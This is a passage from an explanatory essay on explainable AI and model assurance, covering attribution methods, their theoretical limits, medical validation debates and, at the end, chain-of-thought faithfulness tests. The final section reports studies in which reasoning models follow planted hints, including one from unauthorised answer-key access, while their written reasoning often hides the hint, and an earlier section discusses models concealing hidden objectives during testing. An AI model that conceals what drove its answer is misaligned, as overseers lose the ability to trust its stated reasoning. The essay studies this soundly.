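# Explaining a Prediction and Assuring a Model: What a Complete Account of an AI Model Would Contain

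## How does explaining one prediction differ from assuring a model's behaviour?

Explainable AI and AI assurance both try to give people grounds for trusting AI models. Researchers in explainable AI ask why a model produced a particular output, such as refusing a loan or marking a scan as a tumour. People who work in assurance ask whether a model will behave acceptably on all the inputs it receives in use, including unforeseen ones and ones designed to break it. People can easily confuse these questions, because a good reason for one decision looks like a reason to trust the next. Whether it is one depends on exactly what someone claims about the model and on the evidence for that claim.

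### What a trained model is

A model is a function that takes an input *x* and returns an output *f*(*x*). Most current AI uses neural networks, in which the input passes through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. Developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, until the errors are acceptably few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. Developers don't write a rule such as "refuse if income is below £20,000" into a neural network. If the finished network behaves as though it contained that rule, the rule is spread across its weights and somebody has to discover it.

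Trained models do not fit the usual way of making software safe. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, describe how engineers of critical software, in aviation for instance, define the safety requirements first, refine them at each stage of design and verify the product against them. Developers of a trained model instead work in loops: they train it on representative data, measure its performance against criteria such as the number of false alarms, and adjust it until they are satisfied with the results. The model is useful because it generalises to inputs outside its training data, but this also means that no document specifies what it will do with those inputs.

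For example, a bank's loan-scoring model might take one row of a table as input and output "approve" or "refuse". The row lists the applicant's age, income and debt-to-income ratio, the three features in an example from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026). Some kinds of applicant apply every day and others once in ten years. A model's input distribution, *D*, consists of the inputs it will receive and how often each occurs.

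A language-model assistant is a harder case. Its input is any text a user types, plus any documents and web pages that come with it, so nobody can list the possibilities, and *D* shifts as people find new uses. The same prompt can also produce different answers, because the software picks words partly at random. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) had to run every prompt ten times to measure how reliably a model repeats its answer. The product people use also includes filters, web access and other software around the model, so a finding about the model need not hold for the product.

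### Three forms of claim

People who vouch for a model may be making any of three claims.

| | Local explanation | Average-case claim | Worst-case claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | "The model gave output *y* for input *x* because of *z*" | "Failures occur with probability at most *p* over distribution *D*" | "No input in set *S* causes a failure" |
| Loan-scoring model | It refused this applicant because of her income | It wrongly refuses at most one in 1,000 of the bank's applicants | It refuses no applicant who earns £20,000 or more |
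| Assistant | It recommended this dose because of a leaflet the user pasted in | At most one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous medical advice | No message under 200 words makes it disclose another customer's data |
| Evidence | Experiments on this input, or on the computation it set off | A random sample from *D*, with a check on each output | A proof, or a check of every member of *S* |
| What refutes it | Signs that *y* did not depend on *z* | Too many failures in a fresh sample | One failing input |

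"Failure" can only be defined against a specification, a precise statement of what the model must or must not do. The bank can write one from its lending policy. The assistant's specification still needs a definition of "dangerous medical advice" that two doctors would apply in the same way. With a specification, all three become what *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. The paper distinguishes this looser kind of verification from formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof under stated assumptions.

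A small example shows that a local explanation implies neither of the other two claims. Suppose the bank's policy is to approve everyone who earns £20,000 or more and refuse everyone else. One model follows the policy exactly, and both claims are true of it. A second model follows the policy except that a quirk of its training data makes it refuse everyone aged 61. Both models refuse a 34-year-old who earns £18,000, and the correct explanation in both cases is that her income was too low. But if one applicant in a hundred is 61 and earns enough, the second model wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, which is ten times the rate in the table, and it also violates the worst-case claim.

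If the flaw were rarer and affected one applicant in a million, the average-case claim would be true of the flawed model, but the worst-case claim would still be false. A worst-case claim does imply an average-case one, as far as *S* reaches, because if nothing in *S* fails, failures cannot be more frequent than inputs from outside *S*. The difference matters in practice for the assistant, because an attacker searches for a message that works rather than drawing messages at random from *D*.

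Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved a much more general result about models that work on tables of data. They begin with what a user already knows about the model, expressed as a class of functions that it might be, such as all decision trees. One prediction narrows the class to the functions that give the same output for that input. An explanation narrows it further, to the functions for which the same explanation would also be correct. They call the explanation informative if this second narrowing rules out at least one pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. Several popular kinds of explanation rule out none if the class is rich enough, as with trees of unlimited depth, and this holds for any finite number of explanations.

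However, the same explanations become informative if the user knows that the model is simple, such as a shallow tree. A rule that holds without exception for the inputs it covers, such as "everyone on £18,000 gets a refusal", is also informative, even when the model is complex, but anyone who asserts such a rule is making a worst-case claim and needs evidence for it. The standard is also strict, because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could support probable conclusions. Their theorems apply to the loan-scoring model, but they have not extended them to text, so the theorems do not cover the assistant.

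### Why a global explanation is not assurance either

A local explanation accounts for one output on one input. A global explanation accounts for how a model turns inputs into outputs in general, which sounds much closer to assurance. Koriche and Bounia define the two side by side, so it is possible to see what the move from one to the other buys. Choose a small set *K* of features. The local relevance of *K* for an applicant *x* is

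P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) ), where *z* is a random applicant from *D* who matches *x* on every feature in *K*.

If income alone settles her refusal, the set {income} scores close to 1. For global relevance, *x* is random too, so the same formula is averaged over all applicants. {income} may then score low, because for other people the decision depends on income and debt together, and {income, debt-to-income} will score higher. Koriche and Bounia give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal set of limited size just by querying the model. Their guarantee assumes that the features vary independently, which age and income do not.

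Global relevance measures how consistently a few features determine the output, not whether the output is right. A model that refuses everybody gets a perfect score of 1 even when *K* is empty. Because global relevance is an average over *D*, it also barely changes when a fault is rare. In the earlier example, the flaw that affects one applicant in a million lowers the global relevance of income by about two millionths.

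Any explanation, local or global, must also be true of the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Nobody can observe this directly in a large network, so researchers often test for it through prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Levy and colleagues likewise treat forecasting as the main reason people want explanations. The test is sensible, though an observer could predict well from an explanation that misdescribes the computation. A faithful explanation can also be useless. Günther and colleagues point out that simply repeating the model's output is perfectly faithful but teaches nobody anything.

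### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the best-known explanation method, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex one's behaviour near a single input. They distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. One explanation, they wrote, is "not sufficient to evaluate and assess trust in the model as a whole". To help users assess the whole model, they offered SP-LIME, which selects as many predictions as a person is willing to review, choosing ones whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across a dataset.

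In their main test, Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It scored 94.0% on posts held back from training. The explanations showed that it was using words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On new web pages about the same two subjects, it scored 57.3%, not far above chance. A second version, trained without many of the misleading features, scored lower on the held-back posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-back posts would have picked the wrong version. Online workers with no background in machine learning were good at picking the right one after seeing explanations for six documents.

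Explanations can supply evidence about a model, and here they exposed a fault that the accuracy figure did not show. The 94.0% was correct as an average-case claim about newsgroup posts, but it did not carry over to a different *D*. However, the workers established only that one classifier was likely to do better than another. The fault was also common, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples. A fault that affects one document in 10,000 would probably not show up in six explained documents. Because SP-LIME picks its examples for variety instead of at random, nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

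Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, argued that explanation is more closely tied to understanding than to trust, since a person can understand a model without trusting it. Their example is a model that predicts credit-card default from a public dataset. They computed feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to an output, and found that PAY_0, the customer's most recent repayment status, dominated. When they examined the model's errors, they found that it often failed to predict on-time payment if the latest payment was late, and often failed to predict default if recent payments were on time. They judged the model explainable but probably not trustworthy.

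The comparison with real outcomes showed that this model was flawed. The attributions alone would have worried few lenders, because they have good reason to consider whether someone paid last month's bill.

A person can also trust a model without understanding it. Hall and colleagues cite the neural networks that financial firms used to detect fraud years before reliable explanation techniques were widely available. The firms trusted the networks because they performed well. That is average-case evidence, and it is sound as long as fraudsters don't change their behaviour. The guidelines then advise using explanations for understanding and seeking trust more directly, through debugging and tests for discrimination.

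### What assurance has to cover

McDermid and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence. Justification matters because it is easy to make people confident without it. They warn that people who present an interpretation as more rigorous and complete than it is will encourage unjustified trust. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as the activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Behavioural assurance concerns what a model does. It is confidence, justified by evidence, that the model meets stated requirements across a stated range of use.

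Accuracy on typical inputs is only one such requirement, and at least three others go beyond it.

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit by choosing the input, as when a carefully worded message gets the assistant past its safeguards.
- Bias, in the sense Hall and colleagues use, means that a person's chance of a favourable outcome depends on membership of a group, as when the loan-scoring model approves men more often than women.
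- Unexpected failure is harmful behaviour that no attacker provoked and no developer foresaw, like the refusals at age 61.

An assessor's access to the model partly determines how much of this they can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries to a model and observe its outputs, but not to inspect the weights or the intermediate computations. Most outside evaluators of AI models work with black-box access. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect and alter the weights and the internal activity. A bank that built its own loan-scoring model has white-box access to it, while an applicant the bank turned down usually has neither kind of access.

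Black-box access is enough to estimate a failure rate, given a fair sample from the right distribution. However, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that a reliable model and a compromised one can match on accuracy, calibration (whether outcomes the model rates 80% likely happen 80% of the time) and coverage (whether its prediction ranges contain the true value at the stated rate), and still behave differently in deployment. The theorem does not establish how often such pairs occur in practice.

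Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort claims along similar lines. They accept a model's outputs as sufficient evidence for bounds on its bias and robustness, and for showing that it has some capability. They do not consider outputs sufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. They want evidence from inside the network for that claim, but concede that the methods for getting it are not yet mature enough to suffice alone.

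## What does an explanation of a single prediction establish?

Most local explanations are feature attributions. If the loan-scoring model refuses an applicant, an attribution method might give her income a score of −0.8 and her age a score of 0. Whether this means that income decided the case and age played no part depends on the method. Every score is based on comparing the actual input with some alternative, such as an average applicant or a slightly different one, and changing the alternative can change the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works on these methods and concludes that no method is free of assumptions. It also describes a study in which Krishna and colleagues applied six methods across four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the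 features in the same order.

### How three common methods work

LIME, an algorithm by Ribeiro and colleagues, requires only query access to the model. Suppose a classifier *f* has labelled a newsgroup post *x* as "atheism". LIME explains the label in four steps.

1. Represent the post as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. Make thousands of altered copies *z* by deleting words at random, and run the classifier on each copy.
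3. Give each copy a weight according to its nearness to the original, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²), where *D* measures distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model *g*, using only a handful of words, that makes the weighted error Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. For a photograph, the algorithm greys out patches instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words each one used, at most ten for any one review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. They also named two weaknesses. No list of patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because every patch is sepia. And if *f* bends sharply close to *x*, no straight-line model will fit it, although users can measure the misfit on the altered copies.

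Shapley values come from a 1953 solution to a problem in game theory, which is how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to build SHAP, now one of the most popular attribution methods. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Let *v*(*S*) be the output one would expect if one knew only the features in the set *S*. With *n* features, the credit for feature *i* is

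φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In other words, reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when *i* appears, and average over all possible orders. The credits always add up to the difference between this output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing the output has this property along with two more: absent features get nothing, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Their proof fixes the formula once somebody has chosen *v*, but there is more than one reasonable choice.

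Gradient saliency requires access to the network's internals, or at least to its derivatives. The score for feature *i* is ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes very slightly. For *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the scores are *w*₁ and *w*₂. For an image, each pixel has a score, and researchers display the scores as a heat map called a saliency map. Among the variants, SmoothGrad averages the maps from noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network, and Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels.

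### Two correct answers for one prediction

A very small model shows how much depends on the choice of *v*. Let *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, and suppose that *x*₂ always equals *x*₁ and both average 0. For example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ could be annual and monthly income, each rescaled, in a model that uses only the annual figure. The input to explain is (1, 1), and its output is 1.

The interventional convention fills in an unknown feature with values from the whole population, regardless of the known feature's value, while the conditional convention uses that value to estimate the unknown feature.

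| Features known | *v*, interventional | *v*, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The features can be revealed in two orders. Under the interventional convention, *x*₁ moves the output from 0 to 1 in both orders, so it gets a credit of 1 and the other feature gets 0. Under the conditional convention, whichever feature comes first moves the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of 0.5.

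Interventional credits are useful for finding out which inputs the model's calculation uses. Monthly income gets a credit of 0 because changing it would not change the output. Conditional credits are useful for finding out which facts about an applicant are informative about the output, and here monthly income is just as informative as annual income. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a binary version of this example to argue that only the interventional convention makes sense for explaining a model. They also pointed out that Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated these by treating the features as independent, which gives interventional credits.

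Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that the right convention depends on the purpose. They fitted a linear model to health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional credit was zero, but it still received conditional credit because it correlates with waist size and the other inputs.

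Both conventions also have drawbacks, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between them a catch-22. Conditional credits require a second model to describe how the features depend on one another. Interventional credits require running the original model on combinations that never occur, such as a high annual income with an average monthly one, and training has done nothing to make its output sensible for such inputs.

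In the small example, the models *x*₁, *x*₂ and (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 give identical outputs for every applicant whose two incomes match. Conditional credits are 0.5 and 0.5 for all three, so they do not distinguish the models. Interventional credits are 1 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the third. The distinction matters for assurance because the models will disagree about an applicant who has worked for only part of the year and whose two incomes therefore differ.

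### Whether the scores depend on the model

An attribution should at least change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They did this with Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and with smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and clothing. Second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks until each had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. These networks do no better than guessing on new pictures, so explanations of them should look different from explanations of a working network.

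Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation and from its combination with Grad-CAM stayed the same however many layers were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to zero almost at once. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input image remains visible in the map whatever the network computes. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced strikingly similar images.

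These results show that a saliency map can look right to a person and contain no information about the network. It is less clear how far they count against particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the correct object and passed. But passing shows only that a method's scores depend on the network's weights, and such scores can still misdescribe what the network computes.

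### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

An explanation would be most valuable for assurance if it exposed a fault that nobody was looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can do this by deliberately building faulty models. In one task, a model estimated the age category of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers added a hospital's tag to the training images of all the children who had not reached puberty, so that the model could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays switched the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog breeds, and with two other cues,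 a striped pattern and a blurred background.

They compared saliency maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, which gives identical images a score of 1 and unrelated ones a score close to 0. The results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays were as follows.

| Comparison | What a high score means | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | The method finds the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
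| Faulty model's map of an untagged image, against the sound model's map | The fault leaves no trace | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, against the ideal map | The method raises a false alarm | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

If an engineer already suspects that the model relies on the tag and examines tagged images, the explanations will probably highlight the tag. But they will also highlight it considerably if the model ignores it. When the cue was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly, even for someone who knew what to look for.

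The scores for untagged images are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues took them as evidence that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue. But 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity on their own scale, so for three of the four methods the faulty model's maps differed from the sound model's. An engineer could use that difference only by comparing the faulty model with a sound version, and anyone who had a sound version would use it instead. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses the same problem with a score that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some types may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

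The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw no explanations and were not warned about possible cues gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3 and the sound classifier a median of 4, so the maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty model. The median fell to 2 only in the group that was warned and also saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

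In an earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations did help people notice a flaw. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it after seeing ten predictions, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But the conditions were favourable, because the cue was large and visible in the pictures shown, everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf, and the students had all taken a course in machine learning. None of these advantages is present when the cue is a hospital tag on images that the engineer never happens to open.

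### What a credit implies about changing the input

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for every method that is both complete and linear, a positive credit does not reliably mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero credit does not reliably mean that the feature makes no difference. People often make both inferences. A method is complete if its credits sum to *f*(*x*) minus the average output over some baseline set of inputs. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would receive on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

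The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must include something, even a single training example, outside the small neighbourhood that the user cares about. Second, for whatever local behaviour is in question, the models that the user considers possible must include some that behave that way near *x* and follow a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this second condition.

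The case of a single feature shows why the result holds. Completeness then requires the feature's credit to equal *f*(*x*) minus the average output. Two models can share both of these values even if one rises as it passes through *x* and the other falls, because changing a model far from *x* can change its average without affecting its behaviour near *x*. The feature then gets the same credit in both models, but raising it from *x* has opposite effects. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that no rule for inferring local behaviour from the credits can guarantee a better trade-off between correct detections and false alarms than random guessing.

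This result is about guarantees, so it does not show that any particular SHAP value is misleading. It does not apply to a user who knows that the model is linear, which agrees with Günther and colleagues' finding that explanations inform people who already know the model is simple. Nor does it apply to plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. However, the failures are not limited to rare cases. For models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that under mild conditions the credit has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

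They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions would have predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

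Their alternative is to skip the attribution and query the model. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and we want to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries will detect such an effect 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For ten features that vary together, the same task takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially as features are added. Querying directly answers a narrow question, but it does not scale to every question about every input.

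### When features are correlated

Features in real data usually overlap, as loan amount and monthly repayment do. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, measured how much this matters. They generated artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median correlation of about 0.20. Cickovic and Serafino fitted four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME and two methods that measure a feature's average effect. They compared the resulting feature rankings with the true weights, and repeated everything 500 times.

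The rankings were almost perfect when features were independent, but with correlated features the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the method and model, and in some runs it was negative. Features among the true top three often dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

These figures are worrying for anyone who uses attributions to learn what drives defaults. They are weaker evidence about whether attributions describe the model, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with what each fitted model computed. If *x*₁ causes the outcome but a model has learned to use its near-copy *x*₂, an explanation that credits *x*₂ describes the model correctly but counts as an error in this experiment, and a bank would be wrong to conclude from it that *x*₂ causes defaults.

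One remedy is to give credit to groups of related features rather than single features. Cickovic and Serafino suggest groups such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, but note that defining them can itself become a research task. Group scores can capture some functions that individual scores cannot. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves this for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

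### Adding up many local explanations

An explanation of a single prediction covers one case. The most developed attempt to combine many such explanations into an account of the model is SP-LIME, which starts from a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature, filled with the sizes of LIME's coefficients. For text, a feature's overall importance is the square root of its column total. The algorithm then picks cases one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most importance from features missing from its earlier picks. The total importance of the features it covers is guaranteed to be at least 63% of what the best possible selection of the same size would cover.

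Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME, which picks the cases to explain, with simulated users on pairs of models whose accuracy was within 0.1% of each other on validation data but differed by at least 5% on the final test. The difference came from ten artificial features that were informative only in the training and validation data. The simulated users distrusted any of the ten that appeared in the explanations. They chose the better model more often when SP-LIME picked the cases than when the cases were picked at random, especially if they saw only a few. A set of local explanations can therefore show which features a model relies on across a dataset.

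But SP-LIME covers features, not inputs. The loan-scoring model that refuses everyone aged 61 shows the difference. In this example, 80% of applicants earn enough, age and income are independent, and, as before, 1% of applicants are 61 and earn enough. An approval scores 1 and a refusal scores 0. For a 61-year-old who earns £30,000, the interventional Shapley credits are about −0.89 for age and +0.10 for income, so the explanation exposes the flaw. LIME can miss the flaw even for this applicant. The model approves similar people aged 60 and 62, so a straight line fitted evenly around 61 has no slope, and age gets a score of zero.

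The flaw is almost invisible in the explanations for everyone else. The 34-year-old on £18,000 gets a credit of about −0.795 for income and +0.005 for age. In a model without the flaw, her credit for age would be exactly 0. Software estimates these averages from a sample of other applicants, and more than a third of samples of 100 would contain nobody who is 61 and earns enough. With those samples, her credit for age would also be 0. If the flaw affected one applicant in a million, it would almost never show up in these credits.

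Explaining more cases helps only in proportion to how much of the input space they cover. Fifty features with two possible values each have about 10¹⁵ combinations, far more than any bank has customers. Between the explained cases, the model's output could be anything unless something else is known about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change. Local explanations cannot establish such a limit because it is a property of the whole model.

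### Validation in place of explanation

The debate over whether explanations are worth having has been sharpest in medicine. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors justified trust, transparency or protection from bias when they decide about individual patients. They wanted developers instead to validate models rigorously on data from inside and outside the hospitals where the models were built. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), whose roughly fifty authors include Ghassemi, proposes that qualified experts check predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without having to make claims about the model's insides.

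The evidence on how doctors use explanations gives this position some support. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of clinical decision support, cites experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow an AI system and may have made its wrong predictions harder to spot. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation the model has found for a cause. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) is much more favourable to the field, but accepts that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

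Validation is clearly better than attributions for deciding whether to rely on a model. It measures the failure rate directly, while it is hard even to predict from attributions what the model will do if one feature changes. But validation only supports a claim about average performance on the data that somebody thought to collect. Explanations can show what else to test. Words such as "Posting" at the top of an explanation are a good reason to test the newsgroup classifier on web pages as well. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that detected hip fractures partly by recognising the type of scanner. A hospital could validate such a network on its own scanners and get excellent figures without discovering the problem.

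Debugging is therefore the use that is easiest to defend, and Afroogh and colleagues accept it too. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with no training in machine learning to read LIME's explanations of the newsgroup classifier and delete words that seemed irrelevant. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers were considerably more accurate on web pages that none of the workers had seen. This could work even if the explanations were unreliable, because they only had to suggest changes, and the accuracy on new pages showed whether those changes helped.

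Contesting a decision is a more doubtful use of these explanations. Chen and colleagues trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated applicants who reset their highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when features were ranked by interventional credits than by conditional ones. However, the model was a logistic regression, which is close to the best case for attributions, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions cannot guarantee such a result for a neural network. An applicant also cannot change some features, such as her age.

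In her report on a 2023 talk by the theorist Ulrike von Luxburg, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes the argument that a company has little motive to reveal why it refused a loan. Because explanation methods disagree so much, the company can choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition but leaves out what matters, and at worst it can build one that conceals discrimination. An explanation is still useful to the applicant if it makes a claim that can be checked. If the bank tells her that £2,000 more income would have changed the result, a regulator or a court can have the model rerun with that figure.

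In science, attributions can suggest hypotheses. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their average credit recovered the 40 much better than chance, and conditional credits did better than interventional ones because they also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. A biologist with this ranking would still have to test the genes in the laboratory, but could start with the most likely ones.

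## Do a language model's stated reasons and internal traces explain its answers?

Language models allow two kinds of local explanation that a loan-scoring model does not. A language model can write out reasons for an answer in ordinary words, and researchers can trace part of the internal computation that led to a particular word. Either gives a reader a sequence of steps instead of a list of scores, but researchers have to test whether those steps are faithful to the model's actual computation.

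### Testing written reasoning with hints

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates its answer from both the question and this reasoning, so the reasoning can be part of the computation and not just a description of it. But the network also does a great deal of computation that never appears as text, and the chain of thought can leave out whatever decided the answer.

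The usual test of faithfulness is to plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this in four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours one wrong option, for instance a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
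4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the remaining cases in which it does.

Young followed a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%. Unfaithful passages tended to be longer than faithful ones. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

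Young's own test, from March 2026, covered 12 models with downloadable weights, including several newer ones. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. The results also depended on the type of hint and on the judge.

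| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search backed by three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes the answer is C | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list C as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed C | 79.4% | 88.4% |

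The keyword search counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A passage can mention the professor, describe the solution as independent and still arrive at C. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The higher figures from 2026 are therefore poor evidence that written reasoning has become more faithful.

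A model can also switch to one of four options by chance. *CRoS* (2026) makes this less likely by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

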